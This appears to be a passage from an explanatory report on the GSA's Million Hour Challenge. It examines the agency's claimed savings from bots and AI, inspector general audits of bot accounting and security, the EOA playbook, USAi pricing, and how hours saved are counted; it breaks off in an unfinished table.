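In October 2018 Murphy told a conference that one automation project planned for that year would save 10,000 hours a week, according to FedScoop (2018). That is about 520,000 hours a year. She may have been less definite than this suggests, since GovLoop's *How Much Time Could RPA Save Your Agency?* (2018) quotes her as saying that the project "hopes to save" that much. Petersen (2018), in *GSA Seeks to Adopt Automation for Operational Efficiency, Savings*, applied the figure to GSA's use of bots in general. Even on that more generous reading, GSA's reported savings from bots were much smaller:

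| Date | Automations | Hours GSA said they saved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | More than 40 | More than 90,000 | Route Fifty |
| October 2020 | 65 | 200,000 a year | Route Fifty |
| FY2020 financial report | Over 70 | More than 240,000 a year | GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) |
| 2019–2025 | More than 190 | Over 2 million in total | GSA |

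Two years after Murphy spoke, all of GSA's bots together were saving less than 40% of the hours she had expected from one project. The two million hours for 2019–2025 average a little under 300,000 a year, or just over half her figure. GSA separately estimates that it eliminated more than 115,000 hours of annual work and saved another 125,000 a year by simplifying processes. Adding those would bring the annual total close to 520,000, but that total would combine several years of work across the whole agency.

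The savings also seem to have grown more slowly than the number of bots. If 2019 and 2020 together contributed about 300,000 hours, the later years averaged around 340,000 each, roughly 40% more than GSA claimed for FY2020. Over the same period, the number of automations GSA had deployed nearly tripled. Some new bots may have replaced older ones, and GSA had probably automated many of the most time-consuming tasks first.

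The Million Hour Challenge requires an average of 500,000 hours a year, close to what Murphy expected in 2018 and well above the average GSA reports for its bots since then. But if the agency counts bots it was already running in 2025, they could supply more than half of the million hours without any new work.

GSA's overall costs do not clearly show savings from automation either. Its operating costs, as a share of the value of the goods and services it provided, rose from 17.06% in FY2021 to 19.24% in FY2024, according to GSA's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. Many things affect that ratio, and employees may have spent the time they saved on other useful work, so the increase does not mean that the bots failed.

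### The inspector general's audits

In November 2023 the inspector general called GSA's claim that bots saved more than 240,000 hours a year "inaccurate and unreliable". GSA had not confirmed the savings with the employees who used the bots. It also had not tracked what each bot cost, so it couldn't tell whether the programme saved money overall. The auditors recommended that GSA measure both the time saved and the cost of each bot, and GSA acknowledged the findings.

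A similar audit at the Department of Housing and Urban Development found that the department had greatly overstated its savings. It had reported that 14 bots saved 13,644 hours a year, but its inspector general found only seven distinct bots, which saved 1,015 hours, according to Federal Times. GSA's programme was much larger and may have been better run, so it would be wrong to assume that its estimates had the same error.

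In June 2026 GSA's inspector general concluded that the finance office had taken appropriate steps to fix the problems identified in 2023. The auditors examined the office's documents and did limited testing of its new procedures, but did not produce a corrected figure for hours saved. Better procedures should make recent estimates more reliable, but much of the two-million-hour total comes from the years before the 2023 audit.

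#### Security

A second audit, in August 2024, looked at whether GSA ran its bots safely. At the end of 2022 the agency had 119 active bots and had retired 24. Bots can change thousands of records very quickly, and some of GSA's handled Social Security numbers, so a faulty or misused bot could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. GSA's own rules required three kinds of checks:

- continuous monitoring for bots that accessed or moved more data than they should
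- weekly reviews of each bot's activity log by the employees who ran it
- a yearly security review of every bot

GSA met none of these three policy requirements. It never developed the ability to do the monitoring, and the employees who were supposed to review the logs had no access to them. Programme managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA removed all three from its policy.

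The auditors also examined the security plans for 16 systems that bots used. None described the bots' access in the way GSA's policy required, and seven did not mention bots. After learning of this, GSA changed the requirement to a suggestion.

GSA was also late in removing access to retired bots for 55 of the 56 employees who had run them. For almost 10 months after the retirement of a bot that handled sensitive personal information, seven people still had access to it. GSA had not removed the developers' access at all. The audit describes these failures as risks and does not report any misuse of the access.

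GSA's finance and technology chiefs agreed with all seven recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. They wrote that existing controls made it "technically impossible for a bot to erroneously delete thousands of records" before GSA noticed. The inspector general replied that the disputed passage gave background on the general risks of bots, based on a guide from a group that GSA had set up. GSA also agreed to restore the requirement that security plans cover bots.

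As of April 2026, the GSA Office of Inspector General still listed four of the seven recommendations as open. They call for GSA to reassess its bot security policy, enforce it, and review and update the security plans of every system that bots use.

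## How does GSA choose which work to eliminate, optimize or automate?

In its EOA playbook, GSA recommends collecting ideas from staff, audits and maps of existing work, discarding those that would not solve a real problem, and scoring the rest for impact and feasibility. An agency then starts with the projects that score high on both. GSA has published little about the individual projects behind its Million Hour Challenge, so it is hard to tell how closely it follows this procedure itself. Some of the hours may also come from employees' everyday use of AI tools, which would not go through any selection.

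The playbook is advice for other agencies, and much of it is older than the challenge. Two consultants from Management Science & Innovation wrote it with help from GSA staff, according to Government Executive's *GSA to publish ‘Elimination, Optimization and Automation’ playbook for government agencies*. Lynch's foreword presents it as based on lessons from the Million Hour Challenge, but GSA described it in a news release as a collection of lessons from work that began under the first Trump administration at GSA, NASA and the Department of Education.

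In the first of three phases, an agency spends four weeks finding and vetting opportunities. It then spends eight weeks designing solutions, and finally builds them and maintains them for as long as they are in use. Building starts about three months after the search begins, which is quick for a government agency.

### Finding candidates

The agency begins by assembling a group of "change champions" from different levels and offices. GSA warns against including only senior people. The group then looks for work to eliminate, optimize or automate in one or more of three ways.

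GSA can map a process to find its weak steps. The people who run the process and the people who do the work follow it from start to finish, then backwards, and sketch the main steps. They discuss how well each step works and mark the weak ones for closer study. GSA allows up to two weeks for this. Mapping works well for finding where the most time goes, but it depends on accurate data and can miss benefits that are hard to measure. It is also narrower in scope than a survey and does little to involve the wider staff.

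A staff survey reaches the most people. On GSA's sample form, employees suggest tasks to eliminate, optimize or automate, and estimate how many hours a year each idea would save. GSA acknowledges that the answers may be biased or wrong, that checking them takes a lot of work, and that staff will expect action afterwards. The hour estimates are probably the least reliable answers, because few people know exactly how long a task takes them over a year, and anyone who dislikes a task has a reason to overestimate.

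The survey also leaves out contractors. Including them would trigger the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how federal agencies collect information from the public. An agency that relied on the survey could therefore miss contractors' routine work, even if it wanted to count those hours toward its goal.

The agency can also start from problems it already knows about, such as those raised by customer complaints, poor performance figures, audit findings or orders from Congress. These need little checking, and someone usually already wants them fixed. GSA lists the drawbacks of this approach as too much attention to the past, endless analysis, and projects too narrow to solve the underlying problem. Audits of GSA's leasing, construction and contracting work contain many such problems.

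All three methods depend on people who know how the work is done. GSA lists poorly documented processes and knowledge that only a few employees have as common pitfalls. Both problems are worse when many people leave an office without handing over their duties, as happened in GSA's finance office in 2025.

Employees' suggestions seem to have been the largest source of hours saved in GSA's current drive. At a conference in June 2026, Lynch said that 500,000 hours of savings "come from employees stepping up and raising their hands" to point out tasks that GSA could eliminate or optimize, according to Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). He did not say whether the employees were responding to a formal survey.

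Lynch attributed about 400,000 more hours to automation. He linked them to the share of GSA employees who regularly use AI, which he said had risen from around 15% in early 2025 to roughly 70%. If he meant time employees save by using a chatbot for their own tasks, those savings did not require anyone to map, score or approve a project. The playbook's procedure would then describe only part of how GSA is pursuing its goal.

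### Checks, scores and the priority grid

Each proposal must pass two checks. In the validity check, experts from several offices assess whether the problem is real, what evidence supports the proposal, and whether the project would plausibly bring the promised benefit. They then reject the proposal or let it go forward.

An agency can also set a minimum or a target for the hours each automation saves. GSA's bot programme used to aim for 2,000 hours of added capacity per automation, roughly one full-time job, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA’s RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption*. The programme's manager, James Gregory, said the 75 automations it had added by then averaged closer to 3,400. The target was not a strict minimum. One of GSA's fact sheets on PBS's bots describes a program to find missing contract documents that GSA expected to save only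 1,517 hours a year.

The other check covers feasibility, impact and fit with the agency's strategy. Reviewers consider whether a law requires the work, whether suitable technology exists, how long the project would take, and whether it would fix the problem permanently. They also have to name the work the agency would put off to make room for the project. This matters because GSA is short of staff, and the people who could redesign a process are often the ones who keep it running.

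Reviewers then score each project 1, 3, 7 or 9 for impact and again for feasibility. There is no 5, so they can't give a middling score. The two scores place the project on a grid with four priorities:

1. "Low-hanging fruit" has high impact and is easy to do.
2. "Quick wins" are easy but have less impact.
3. "Major projects" have high impact but need a lot of time or money, so an agency should assess them early and wait to start them.
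4. "Thankless tasks" are difficult and achieve little, and GSA advises avoiding them.

Quick wins rank above major projects because early successes help persuade executives and staff that the effort is worthwhile. At GSA, dropping a report would be a quick win, while speeding up full lease competitions would probably be a major project. Putting quick wins first is sensible for a new programme, but an agency risks continually picking easy projects and never getting to its worst problems.

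The playbook includes six sample projects with scores. The last column below assumes that scores of 7 and 9 are high and scores of 1 and 3 are low.

| Sample project | Type | Impact | Feasibility | Projected hours saved | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the steps needed to find project data | Eliminate | 7 | 9 | 1,000 | Low-hanging fruit |
| Drop duplicate travel-approval software | Eliminate | 3 | 9 | 4,800 | Quick win |
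| Give each project a single ID number | Optimize | 9 | 9 | None | Low-hanging fruit |
| Keep reports and dashboards in one place | Optimize | 7 | 7 | 1,200 | Low-hanging fruit |
| Collect review comments in one system | Automate | 9 | 9 | None | Low-hanging fruit |
| Feed spending data into performance tracking | Automate | 9 | 1 | 5,400 | Major project |

An agency that followed the grid would start with four projects that save 2,200 hours in total, before the two that save 10,200. That order is reasonable if impact includes fewer errors and better service, as it should. But the Million Hour Challenge counts only hours, which gives GSA a reason to depart from its own ranking and favour the projects that save the most hours. For example, giving each project a single ID number could spare many people a lot of confusion, but on these figures it would add no hours to the total.

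The categories also overlap. The first project on the list counts as elimination, but the agency would carry it out by building an automated report that makes the manual search unnecessary. Any split of GSA's savings between elimination and automation, including Lynch's, therefore depends partly on how someone labeled projects like this one.

### Why elimination comes before automation

In the design phase, the team makes a more detailed map of each process that passed the checks. GSA's example is a request for paid leave. Employees check their leave balance in one system 250 times a month, which takes four minutes each time. They enter requests in another system 200 times a month, which takes eight minutes each time. They also send 375 emails a month to tell supervisors about their requests, at two minutes each.

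Together these steps take about 56 hours a month, and entering the requests accounts for nearly half of that. The map also shows almost two emails for every request. If the leave system notified supervisors automatically, employees could save more than 12 hours a month by not sending those emails, and there would be no need to build a bot to write them.

The team is supposed to consider eliminating the work first. On its web page *The three pillars of EOA*, GSA suggests asking who values the work, what would happen if it stopped, and which law or policy requires it. If the work has to continue, the team looks for ways to simplify, standardize or automate it. The finance office had come to this order by accident. At an online event that Route Fifty covered in 2020, Badorrek said the team on an early automation pilot had found that it could "just stop doing the work".

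Eliminating a task saves all the time it takes, whereas automating it usually leaves some work to do. For example, PBS issues more than 10,000 contract changes a year and has a bot that cuts the time to process one from an hour to about ten minutes. If PBS could do without some of these changes, it would save the full hour on each.

Deciding to stop a task takes two meetings of no more than two hours each. At the first, the person proposing the change presents the evidence, and anyone affected can raise concerns. The proposer then looks into those concerns, and the group decides at the second meeting. Although its guide puts elimination first, GSA warns against both being too cautious about elimination and having "a misguided elimination-first mindset". This probably means that a team should always ask whether a task can go but should not assume that it can. A financial check that seldom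 finds an error may still be worth keeping if the rare error is expensive.

The warning against automating an inefficient process makes sense because a bot repeats every step it is given, including the pointless ones. Once the bot is running, people are under less pressure to remove those steps, and changing the process also means changing the bot.

PBS, for example, had more than 2,000 abandoned purchase requests from earlier years in its contracting system. Cancelling one took around 20 minutes and needed two approvals, so PBS planned a bot to prepare the cancellations and send them for approval twice a year. Under the playbook's order, the team would first find out why employees left so many requests open and whether two approvals are necessary to cancel one. PBS may have done that, but GSA's fact sheet covers only the bot.

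GSA's current managers endorse this order. Chris Grigsby, acting director of its Office of Digital Finance, said in July 2026 that the goal was not "to automate for the sake of automation" but to question old ways of working, according to FedScoop's *Federal IT leaders to agencies* (2026). However, GSA's web page about the initiative lists an "emphasis on automation" first among the differences between EOA and traditional process improvement. An agency that followed that page could easily start by automating.

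### One project from idea to use

The playbook's templates for approving, planning and introducing a project all use the example of a bot that looks up the records of companies bidding for government contracts. Before awarding a contract, a contracting officer must decide whether the company is "responsible", meaning capable of doing the work, as Rawat explains in *Contractor Responsibility Considerations in the GSA FSS Program* (2026). The officer searches for the company in two federal databases, SAM.gov and FAPIIS.gov, then summarizes the findings for the contract file. GSA can't eliminate the decision because federal purchasing rules require it, but the search suits a bot because it follows fixed rules.

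The team makes its case in a short charter. In the example, the project scores 7 for impact, because contracting officers badly need the time, and 7 for feasibility. GSA already has the technology, but getting access to the systems could be a problem. The charter allows 120 hours for a developer and 40 for an analyst, and the project is projected to save 4,000 hours a year.

Work then goes through these steps:

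- The team spends 60 days studying how officers do the task, checking what access the bot will need, and writing a process design document. The document lists what goes into the bot, what comes out, which systems it uses and every rule it follows.
- Developers have 30 days to build, test and launch the bot. They stay in regular contact with the office that owns the process.
- Security staff confirm that the bot's use of accounts, networks and files does not put GSA's systems at risk. Privacy staff check that it can see only the data it needs and keeps them no longer than necessary.
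- Contracting officers try out the bot and approve the results before it goes into regular use.
- After the launch, developers watch the bot closely in everyday use, a period that GSA calls "hypercare". The playbook sets no length for it.

The design document deserves the most care because a developer who has never bought anything for the government will build whatever it describes, and any mistake in it will be repeated in every search. The bot only collects information, so the contracting officer still has to judge whether an old dispute or a poor performance review makes the company a bad choice.

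Approvals are the most likely cause of delay. GSA lists failure to plan for security and privacy reviews as a common mistake, and 30 days leaves little time to make changes a reviewer asks for. The inspector general's 2024 audit of GSA's bots also found that the agency had handled this step badly.

The sample plan also prepares employees, with a survey before the launch, written procedures, live training and another survey afterwards. GSA then recommends asking the process owner about once a year whether the bot still does what people need, and comparing results with the original projection. That comparison would address the finding by GSA's Office of Inspector General that the agency lacked evidence for its bots' savings.

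This is a template, not a record of a real project. It lists Mary, John and Janet Smith as the team and gives the project two ID numbers. Its bot searches by DUNS number, an older company identifier, although bidders now need a Unique Entity ID, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources*.

GSA built a bot for this task that was in use by 2022, and later designed a more ambitious one, CODY, to extend it. CODY compiles data on a company into a checklist that includes unpaid federal debts and bans on receiving contracts. GSA also planned for it to draft the officer's memo. According to FedScoop, CODY was ready for use across the government after three years of development, while the template allows 90 days. The comparison is not quite fair, because CODY does more and GSA had to make it work for other agencies, but the template's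 schedule still looks realistic only for a simple bot that uses systems the team can already access.

### GSA Labs

Lynch's GSA Labs programme began with problems that senior leaders wanted fixed, whereas a staff survey collects ideas from the people who do the work. GSA picked 30 of more than 300 applicants to work on five problems.

GSA planned to form small teams of employees from different offices, each with an executive sponsor. According to Washington Technology, Lynch said in his April speech that the goal was "trying to create interoperable systems and processes", meaning ones that work together. This is hard for a single office to do, so a mixed team is a reasonable approach, with a senior sponsor who can settle disputes between offices.

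The programme's obvious weakness is time, because participants took on these problems on top of full-time jobs at an agency where workloads had risen sharply. Lynch hoped the programme would also develop the employees' careers, which might matter more in the long run than the five projects. He said its future after the first year was "a bit up in the air", and he has since left GSA. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have published the five problems or any results.

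### Named projects from 2026

GSA has promoted the method more than it has documented its own recent use of it. GSA invites readers to explore "success stories" on its website about colleagues who improved everyday tasks. Outside that collection, it is hard to find a description of the old process, the change and the time saved for any named GSA project that began under the Million Hour Challenge. The bots GSA describes in most detail, such as CLARA and HACMAN, are several years old.

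Two events in 2026 could have filled this gap. On May 12, more than 2,000 people watched GSA's internal technology showcase, which had sessions on the playbook and on uses of AI across the agency. Lynch hoped for a larger audience at a government-wide event in July. GSA's notice for that event, *Federal Emerging Technology Showcase* (2026), promised that leaders would highlight efforts to eliminate, optimize and automate work, including the Million Hour Challenge.

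The July 30 showcase drew just over 1,400 people online and a few dozen in person. FedScoop's report of the event names no finished GSA project. Its most specific examples came from the Office of Personnel Management, whose technology chief said the agency pays bonuses to employees who innovate with AI and sends engineers to sit with other offices and rethink their work. GSA's speakers may have given examples that the reporter left out.

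In June, Shive mentioned one use of AI, saying it had greatly improved the rate at which Login.gov verifies people's identities. That benefits the public, but Nextgov's account does not connect it to staff hours.

GSA's running totals don't show a surge of new projects either. The playbook gives a total of more than 190 automations through 2025, and in October 2026 GSA said its EOA team had delivered over 200 solutions since the start. Both figures are rounded and may not cover the same things. But if they are roughly comparable, the team added few large projects in the first year of the challenge, and most of the hours Lynch reported in June must have come from small changes within offices and from employees using AI on their own.

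## What software does the automating?

Most of the automations GSA has described in detail are bots that follow fixed rules. Its employees have also taken up AI chatbots quickly since 2025. AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps themselves, have a much smaller role. GSA's latest AI inventory lists only one, which was not yet in use. More than half of the hours Lynch reported in June 2026 came from dropping or simplifying work, which may need no new software.

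### Bots, document readers, chatbots and agents

GSA's playbook recommends choosing software by asking whether a task needs "situational human judgement" and, if it doesn't, whether its data are structured. Structured data arrive in the same format every time, like the entries in an online form. The text of an email is unstructured.

If every contractor's invoice arrives as an online form, for example, an RPA bot can copy the amount into the payment system and compare it with the order. Some bots run alone, while "attended" ones need an employee to take part.

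If the invoices are PDFs and scans with different layouts, GSA first needs document-reading software to find the amount on each page and turn it into structured data for the bot. A generative AI chatbot suits tasks without written rules, such as drafting an email to the contractor about an amount that looks wrong, but its exact wording can't be known in advance. An agent told to resolve the mismatch might look up the order, email the contractor and correct the record, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last.

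| Software | Input it needs | Typical failure | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPA bot | Structured data and exact rules | Stops, or repeats one error many times, when a form or screen changes | Test the rules before launch, then review logs and rejected cases |
| Document reader | Scans, PDFs and emails, ideally of a familiar type | Misreads a figure or picks the wrong one | Check samples and doubtful readings |
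| Chatbot | A request in ordinary language, plus any relevant documents | Gives a fluent answer that is wrong or incomplete | Read each answer before using it |
| Agent | A goal, and access to the systems involved | Takes a wrong action and builds later steps on it | Limit its access, approve important actions and review what it did |

The time each tool saves depends partly on how much checking it needs. A well-tested bot can process thousands of records with little attention. With a chatbot, the time an employee spends reading and correcting a draft must be subtracted from the time saved in writing it. An agent could save more time than either on a complicated task, unless someone has to approve every step.

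### GSAi and USAi

GSA rolled out GSAi, a chatbot for its own staff, in March 2025. That August it launched a platform for many agencies, USAi, which grew out of GSAi. USAi began as a six-month trial, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*.

The platform consists of a chatbot for employees, an application programming interface (API) that lets programmers connect an agency's other software to the same AI models, and a console where managers can track use and compare models. GSA's chief AI officer, Zachary Whitman (2025), wrote in *AI strategies and compliance plan* that every GSA employee had access to the chatbot. He wrote that its uses included drafting documents, summarizing meeting notes, writing first-draft code and finding policy guidance. New employees can also ask it about benefits and IT procedures.

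USAi offers models from several companies, and users can send the same request to more than one model and compare the answers. At launch the models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. GSA had considered up to six other suppliers, including Amazon and xAI, according to Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* (2025). By April 2026 it had added Amazon, xAI and Microsoft, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026).

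The biggest disruption came on February 27, 2026, when GSA announced it was removing Anthropic from USAi and from its main purchasing schedule, after President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A federal court in California paused that order on March 26, and GSA (2026) then said it would restore Anthropic's products, including in "GSA Chat", which appears to be its staff chatbot. A team that had built a routine around Anthropic's Claude models would have had to switch with almost no notice. Having several suppliers on one platform probably made switching easier, but any saving that relies on one company's model could be lost through a similar decision.

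#### Data safeguards

Federal employees and contractors can enter government information into the chatbot, according to USAi's *Experience the best of American SI innovation*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's new term for AI on much of its website.) Whitman wrote that USAi is authorized under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, and that GSA's AI systems use encryption, identity controls and logging. GSA does not allow sensitive data in an AI system without explicit clearance and a formal security approval. The team that built USAi limited what each user can access and added instructions to restrict the models' answers.

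Monitoring seems to have been less settled. Whitman described detailed tracking of how people use USAi, but wrote in September 2025 that GSA was still evaluating tools to continuously monitor generative AI. GSA has since announced a partnership with the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop better ways to test AI models before agencies use them in real work.

### How many GSA employees use AI?

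In June 2026, Lynch said the share of staff who regularly used AI had risen from around 15% to roughly 70%, Nextgov reported. Nextgov did not define "regular" use, which could mean every day or once a month. Lynch may also have been counting tools other than USAi, such as the Gemini assistant in Google's office software.

The 15% figure dates from before GSA gave its whole staff a chatbot, so a large increase was likely. The workforce also shrank by nearly 40% over roughly the same period. For every 1,000 employees in early 2025, 150 would have been regular users. If about 600 of those jobs remained by June 2026, 70% would be 420 people. Adoption would still have been rapid, with the number of regular users nearly tripling while the percentage more than quadrupled.

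GSA could probably clarify what "regular" means, because USAi records user activity and the number of requests. GSA does not appear to have published how many employees use the chatbot each week or what they use it for. Those figures would measure use rather than time saved, since someone who has the chatbot write one email a week and someone who drafts contract documents with it all day could both count as regular users.

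### Will USAi do the million hours of work?

Like the Guava News digest, FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* gave AI most of the credit for the challenge. It reported that AI was saving the agency almost a million hours, and that 500,000 of those hours came from employees who had found processes that GSA could optimize or eliminate by using AI.

In Nextgov's fuller quotation, Lynch does not mention AI when he describes those employees' suggestions. A suggestion to drop a pointless report, for example, would save hours without AI taking over the work. FEDmanager's mistake is understandable, because Nextgov also reported that these savings came from showing staff the benefits of AI and automation.

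The playbook offers even less evidence that USAi does most of the automating. It never mentions USAi or GSAi. The only automation it follows from proposal to launch is an RPA bot, and it refers readers to a federal RPA guide for further advice. It mentions AI mainly in lists of technologies an agency might use.

The playbook may understate how much GSA relies on AI now, because much of its advice predates the spread of AI chatbots. But even if AI accounted for all of the 400,000 hours that Lynch credited to technology, its share of the 900,000 hours he had reported by June would be only 44%, and smaller if GSA's rule-based bots contributed.

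### What GSA has deployed

Agencies must list their uses of AI, and GSA's inventory for 2025 has 49 entries. GSA had deployed 17 of them and was piloting three. It was still developing or buying the other 29.

The deployed tools include GSAi, USAi and Gemini. GSA also has a chatbot that answers questions about its leasing guide and a language model that analyses its building portfolio. Several of the other tools use older kinds of AI to sort purchases into categories, check product photos or detect cyberattacks. GSA classifies 19 of the 49 entries as generative AI, and six of those were in use.

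Many of the tools that could relieve the busiest offices were not ready. Contracting staff who use ASSIST, one of GSA's purchasing systems, spend 45 minutes to an hour entering the data for each contract. GSA was developing a tool to cut that time by 80%. Another would shorten searches in ASSIST from as much as five minutes to 30 seconds, though saving 1,000 hours would take more than 13,000 such searches. A third would produce early office layouts in one to three days instead of weeks or months. These savings are targets, and faster layouts may reduce customers' waiting time more than GSA's labour.

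GSA linked two of the unfinished tools directly to its staff losses. One, SINSpector, would look for prohibited or misplaced products in GSA's online store. The other would write descriptions of surplus property from photographs.

The only inventory entry that GSA classifies as agentic AI would answer customers' questions about order status and open a case if there was a problem with a delivery. Whitman's strategy describes more ambitious agents that would gather regulations, check information and make recommendations for contracting officers. The inventory lists no such agent in use, so that description is best read as a plan. GSA was also still working to link its RPA bots to a cloud AI service that could read invoices, receipts and emails. The agency had begun using software to read leases by 2022, but this technology was not yet a routine part of the bot programme.

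The inventory is an incomplete guide to the Million Hour Challenge. GSA last updated the web page in April 2026, so some tools may have gone into use since. The inventory omits ordinary RPA bots because they do not count as AI. GSA also appears to group much of its staff's everyday chatbot use into a single entry, although that use could save more time than dozens of specialized tools.

### What the software costs

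GSA does not appear to have published what it spends on AI for its own staff. It does publish the prices it negotiates for all agencies through OneGov. The first deals cost almost nothing: in August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that an agency could have Claude for up to a year for $1. Some of those offers have since given way to charges based on use. GSA's *Buy SI* gave these terms on November 25, 2026:

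| Product | Price to federal agencies | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | 40% discount on tokens | January 2029 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | 50% discount on tokens | December 2028 |
| Google's Gemini | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI's Grok | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

AI companies measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of text, often parts of words. Under token pricing, every request adds to the agency's bill, whereas extra requests are free under a flat fee. An agent working through many steps can use far more tokens than an employee asking a chatbot one question. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cited analysts at Gartner who find such bills hard to predict. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for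 much of the cost. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly.

Google has extended its Gemini price beyond the original term. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported the latest extension in November. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity could all become more expensive before the Million Hour Challenge ends in September 2027. AI was unusually cheap during the challenge's first year, so that year's costs are a poor guide to what the same savings would cost later.

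In June 2026, Government Executive reported GSA's estimate that OneGov had saved the government $1.15 billion. In August, Robles (2026) reported an estimate of over $1.6 billion in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*. Both totals cover many agencies and kinds of software, so neither measures the cost or benefit of AI at GSA.

#### USAi is no longer free

GSA planned to start charging other agencies for USAi in FY2027, which began on October 1, 2026. On September 1, it updated its website to list a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to MeriTalk. Agencies would thus pay for the platform and also cover what AI companies charge for the agencies' usage. GSA gave no amounts, and its November price list still had none.

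Until then, USAi had relied on a fund that receives money from Congress and payments from agencies. GSA told Nextgov/FCW that charging would let it improve the platform and meet rising demand without depending only on that fund. The service was still free as more agencies joined. Fifteen were using it in April, and by June Lynch put the number at more than 25, with another 16 due to join by the end of the year.

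*What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reported GSA's case for paying for USAi. Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, said in October that it spares agencies months of purchasing, testing and security approvals. That is a reasonable argument for a small agency with few technical staff, but a large department with its own contracts and approvals has less to gain, particularly while some companies sell direct access for less than a dollar.

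### The rules on using AI

Two 2025 memos from the White House budget office set the main federal rules on AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use it, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA also added its own contract clause for AI purchases around the start of October 2026. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to a draft, partly because it might have excluded open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

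A committee with members from across GSA reviews each proposed use of AI. Before a system goes into regular use, it needs a security approval and a privacy assessment, and GSA must list it in the public inventory. The agency then reviews it every year. "High-impact" uses, such as Login.gov's face matching to verify identities, also need an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan, results from real-world tests and continuing human review.

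Most of the work in the Million Hour Challenge, such as drafting, searching and copying data, probably falls outside the high-impact category, so the main protection against a bad answer is the employee who asked for it. The staff cuts that make AI attractive to GSA also weaken this protection, because employees with heavy workloads have less time to check answers.

The deputy administrator chairs the board that decides how much AI risk GSA will accept and approves high-impact uses, with the chief AI officer as co-chair. Lynch's departure in September 2026 therefore left a gap in AI oversight as well as in the challenge.

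## How are the hours counted, and how much work is a million hours?

GSA's published method estimates, before a project starts, how much time employees spend on a task in a year. The agency does not appear to have published how it calculates the total for the Million Hour Challenge, and officials have described the hours in different ways. If the million hours are a two-year total, they equal about 240 full-time jobs, less than a tenth of the staff time that GSA's Public Buildings Service alone has lost since 2024.

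### The formula

The sample charter in GSA's EOA playbook uses this calculation:

hours saved per year = number of people who do the task × average hours each spends on it per week × 52

The charter's example is the bot that looks up the records of companies bidding for contracts, which is projected to save 4,000 hours a year, or about 77 hours a week. That could mean 77 contracting officers who each spend an hour a week on these searches, or 154 who each spend half an hour. GSA does not say how many officers do the searches or how much time each one spends on them.

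Building the bot takes 160 hours of developer and analyst time, which the agency would recover in a little over two weeks on these figures. If the bot saved only a tenth of the projected hours, the agency would still recover that time in about five months. A rough estimate is therefore good enough for deciding whether to build the bot, but it is much less suitable for a public total, because any error in the estimate produces an equally large error in the claimed saving.

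The weekly hours are the weakest input. If 77 officers each report an hour a week but spend 45 minutes, the yearly saving falls from 4,000 hours to 3,000. Multiplying by 52 can also inflate the result, because federal employees get 11 public holidays and between 13 and 26 days of annual leave. Someone with 20 days of leave works about 46 weeks a year, so if officers describe a normal working week, the formula overstates the yearly total by around 13%.

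The formula also counts all the time people spend on a task. This is correct if the task disappears, but in this example an officer still has to read what the bot found.

### Counting transactions instead

The playbook's leave-request example allows a different calculation. It gives the number of times employees carry out each step in a month and the minutes each step takes, which yields these annual totals:

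| Step | Times a month | Minutes each time | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the leave balance | 250 | 4 | 200 |
| Enter the request | 200 | 8 | 320 |
| Email the supervisor | 375 | 2 | 150 |
| Total | | | 670 |

Dropping the email step would save 150 hours a year, or 22% of the total.

These inputs are better than employees' guesses. In the example, the volumes come from system records and an email audit, and the two minutes per email come from a timed trial. The times for the other two steps come from system uptime logs, which are less reliable because they may include time when an employee had the page open but was doing something else.

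Counting transactions works especially well for small tasks. Suppose the office in the example has 200 employees. Each would spend just under four minutes a week on leave requests, an amount of time few people could estimate accurately. If they all rounded it up to six minutes, or a tenth of an hour, the playbook's formula would give 1,040 hours a year instead of 670.

The example also shows that the time a project frees can be hard to use. The 150 hours consist of 4,500 emails that take two minutes each. In an office of 200, each employee would gain 45 minutes a year, two minutes at a time. Employees would probably welcome one less chore, but no manager could use the saved time to assign anyone new work. A bot that does half of one person's job, by contrast, gives that person 20 hours a week for other work. Both kinds of hours count equally toward GSA's goal.

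GSA has counted transactions for some of its bots. For HACMAN, the purchasing bot, GSA assumed that each order saved about 15 minutes. The number of orders comes from actual use, so the main uncertainty is how long an employee would have taken. Discontinued reports have no transactions to count. A chatbot's logs can show how many requests employees made, but not how long the same work would have taken without it.

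### What the estimates leave out

GSA warns that the playbook's figures for eliminated and simplified work are unaudited estimates made before the projects went into use. They are meant to help the agency decide which projects to do first, and GSA describes them as estimates of "the manual process' annual capacity in hours".

The time a manual process used to take is the right measure if GSA has abolished the task, but it can be much too high if GSA has only simplified the task, because employees still do the shorter version. If GSA dropped the emails from the leave process but counted the whole process, it would record 670 hours instead of 150. The note is too brief to show whether GSA counts the whole process or only the part that a project removes.

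The formula doesn't subtract time spent maintaining a bot, checking its work, or still doing the task by hand. The contractor check shows how much these could matter. GSA credited its own earlier bot for this job with half an hour per check, and at that rate 4,000 hours would be 8,000 checks a year. The deductions below are illustrative assumptions, except for the building time, which comes from the playbook.

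| Item | Hours |
|---|---|
| Projected saving from 8,000 checks | 4,000 |
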